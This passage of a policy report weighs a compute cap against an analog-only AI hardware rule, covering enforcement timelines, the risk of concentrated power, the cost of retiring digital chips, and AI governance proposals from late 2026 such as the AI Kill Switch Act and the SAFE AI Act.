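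Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip tools would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough as owners replaced old chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari expects control over advanced chip-making to weaken between 2032 and 2036, so even an immediate start would leave little margin. Laws that assume the tools already exist would be unenforceable, so Ansari recommends funding the research first.

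Enforcement of a cap on amount could improve as the tools arrived, because each new digital chip could include them. An analog-only rule would benefit much less, because it would ban the new AI chips that could include the tools, and the old chips still in circulation wouldn't have them. To find illegal digital AI, inspectors would depend mainly on site visits, power records and informants.

### Concentration of power

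A common objection to strict control of computing is that it would give too much power to whoever runs it. Ansari cites warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse chip registries, and adds that large AI companies could influence the rules to shut out smaller competitors and academic researchers. If the United States could remotely disable chips anywhere in the world, every country that imported them would also be vulnerable to American pressure.

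This problem is worse with some mechanisms than others. An official can estimate how much computing a site does from its electricity meter, and a registry adds the owner's name. Monitoring individual jobs can expose private data and trade secrets, and a remote off-switch can stop a hospital's computers as easily as an AI developer's. A moderate cap that relied on registration and occasional inspections would concentrate much less power than a system in which every chip needed regular permission to run.

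Governments could also share authority, for example by requiring several of them to approve a decision. A deadlock would shut down all the chips if they needed a majority to renew their licences, but it would let a violator continue if stopping the chips required a majority vote. Nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

An analog-only rule would do badly on this measure unless its exceptions were very limited. Banning production at the factory requires little surveillance, but preventing people from running AI on the remaining digital computers requires a lot. Exceptions would also be dangerous, because a government that exempted its own army or intelligence services would have digital AI while everyone else was limited to analog machines. A cap can have exemptions too, but under a cap companies and other countries would still have their own digital AI.

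### The cost of giving up digital AI hardware

Part of the cost would be the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that an H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025. Owners would lose about $31 billion for every million such chips they had to retire, not counting the buildings and power supplies. They could recover some of this by using the chips for science or graphics, but those uses might need far fewer chips.

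Losing AI services would probably cost more. Today's analog chips hold so few weights that one copy of a leading model would take thousands of them, and a popular service would need many copies. Until manufacturers could supply enough chips, businesses would have to do without models they already relied on. Losing new models would be worse still, because nobody has trained a large model on analog hardware.

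Banning all powerful digital chips would be easier to enforce than banning only their use for AI, because violations of the narrower ban would be hard to detect. But the broader ban would also impose economic costs by taking the chips away from everyone else who relies on them.

Someone who expects advanced AI to cause a catastrophe might accept any of these drawbacks in return for a long enough delay. But a cap could delay AI just as much while leaving existing services running, so an analog-only rule would be worth the extra disruption only if it had some other benefit. The main candidate is the limit on copying and sharing that Hinton describes, and a rule would have to require mortal hardware, not just analog hardware, to secure it.

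### Proposals in late 2026

The main proposals of late 2026 would limit what AI can do, how fast it improves or how much compute people can use. As reported, none would restrict AI to a particular kind of hardware.

The White House accord, which President Trump signed with the heads of six technology companies in September, is voluntary. It relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

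OpenAI went further on 30 November, when it called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, to be raised as safeguards improve. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company would measure progress partly by perplexity, the measure of prediction described earlier. Such a limit would apply equally to analog and digital systems because it depends on the model's output.

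The United States and China have begun a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue covers methods for testing models and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but includes no commitment to slow development. In November, Bessent said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Trump said on the same trip that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A treaty requiring both countries to give up digital AI is therefore very unlikely for now.

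Congress may do more, because Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders plans to reintroduce a bill that would suspend the development of advanced AI until regulators set safety requirements, and permanently ban superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he and other lawmakers earlier proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. That moratorium comes closer to a hardware limit, but it would restrict the amount of computing rather than the type of hardware, and would presumably apply to analog data centres as well as digital ones.

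The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it covers a system only if the computing used to train it would cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and the system earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The cost test is the same for all hardware, but if analog training became much cheaper, a very capable model could fall below the $100 million threshold.

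A draft of the SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties, leaves more room for a hardware limit than any other proposal. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would let a federal agency set bounds on the growth of AI capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is clearly an input, so the agency could probably cap the amount. It is much less clear that the wording would let the agency dictate the kind of chip. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.
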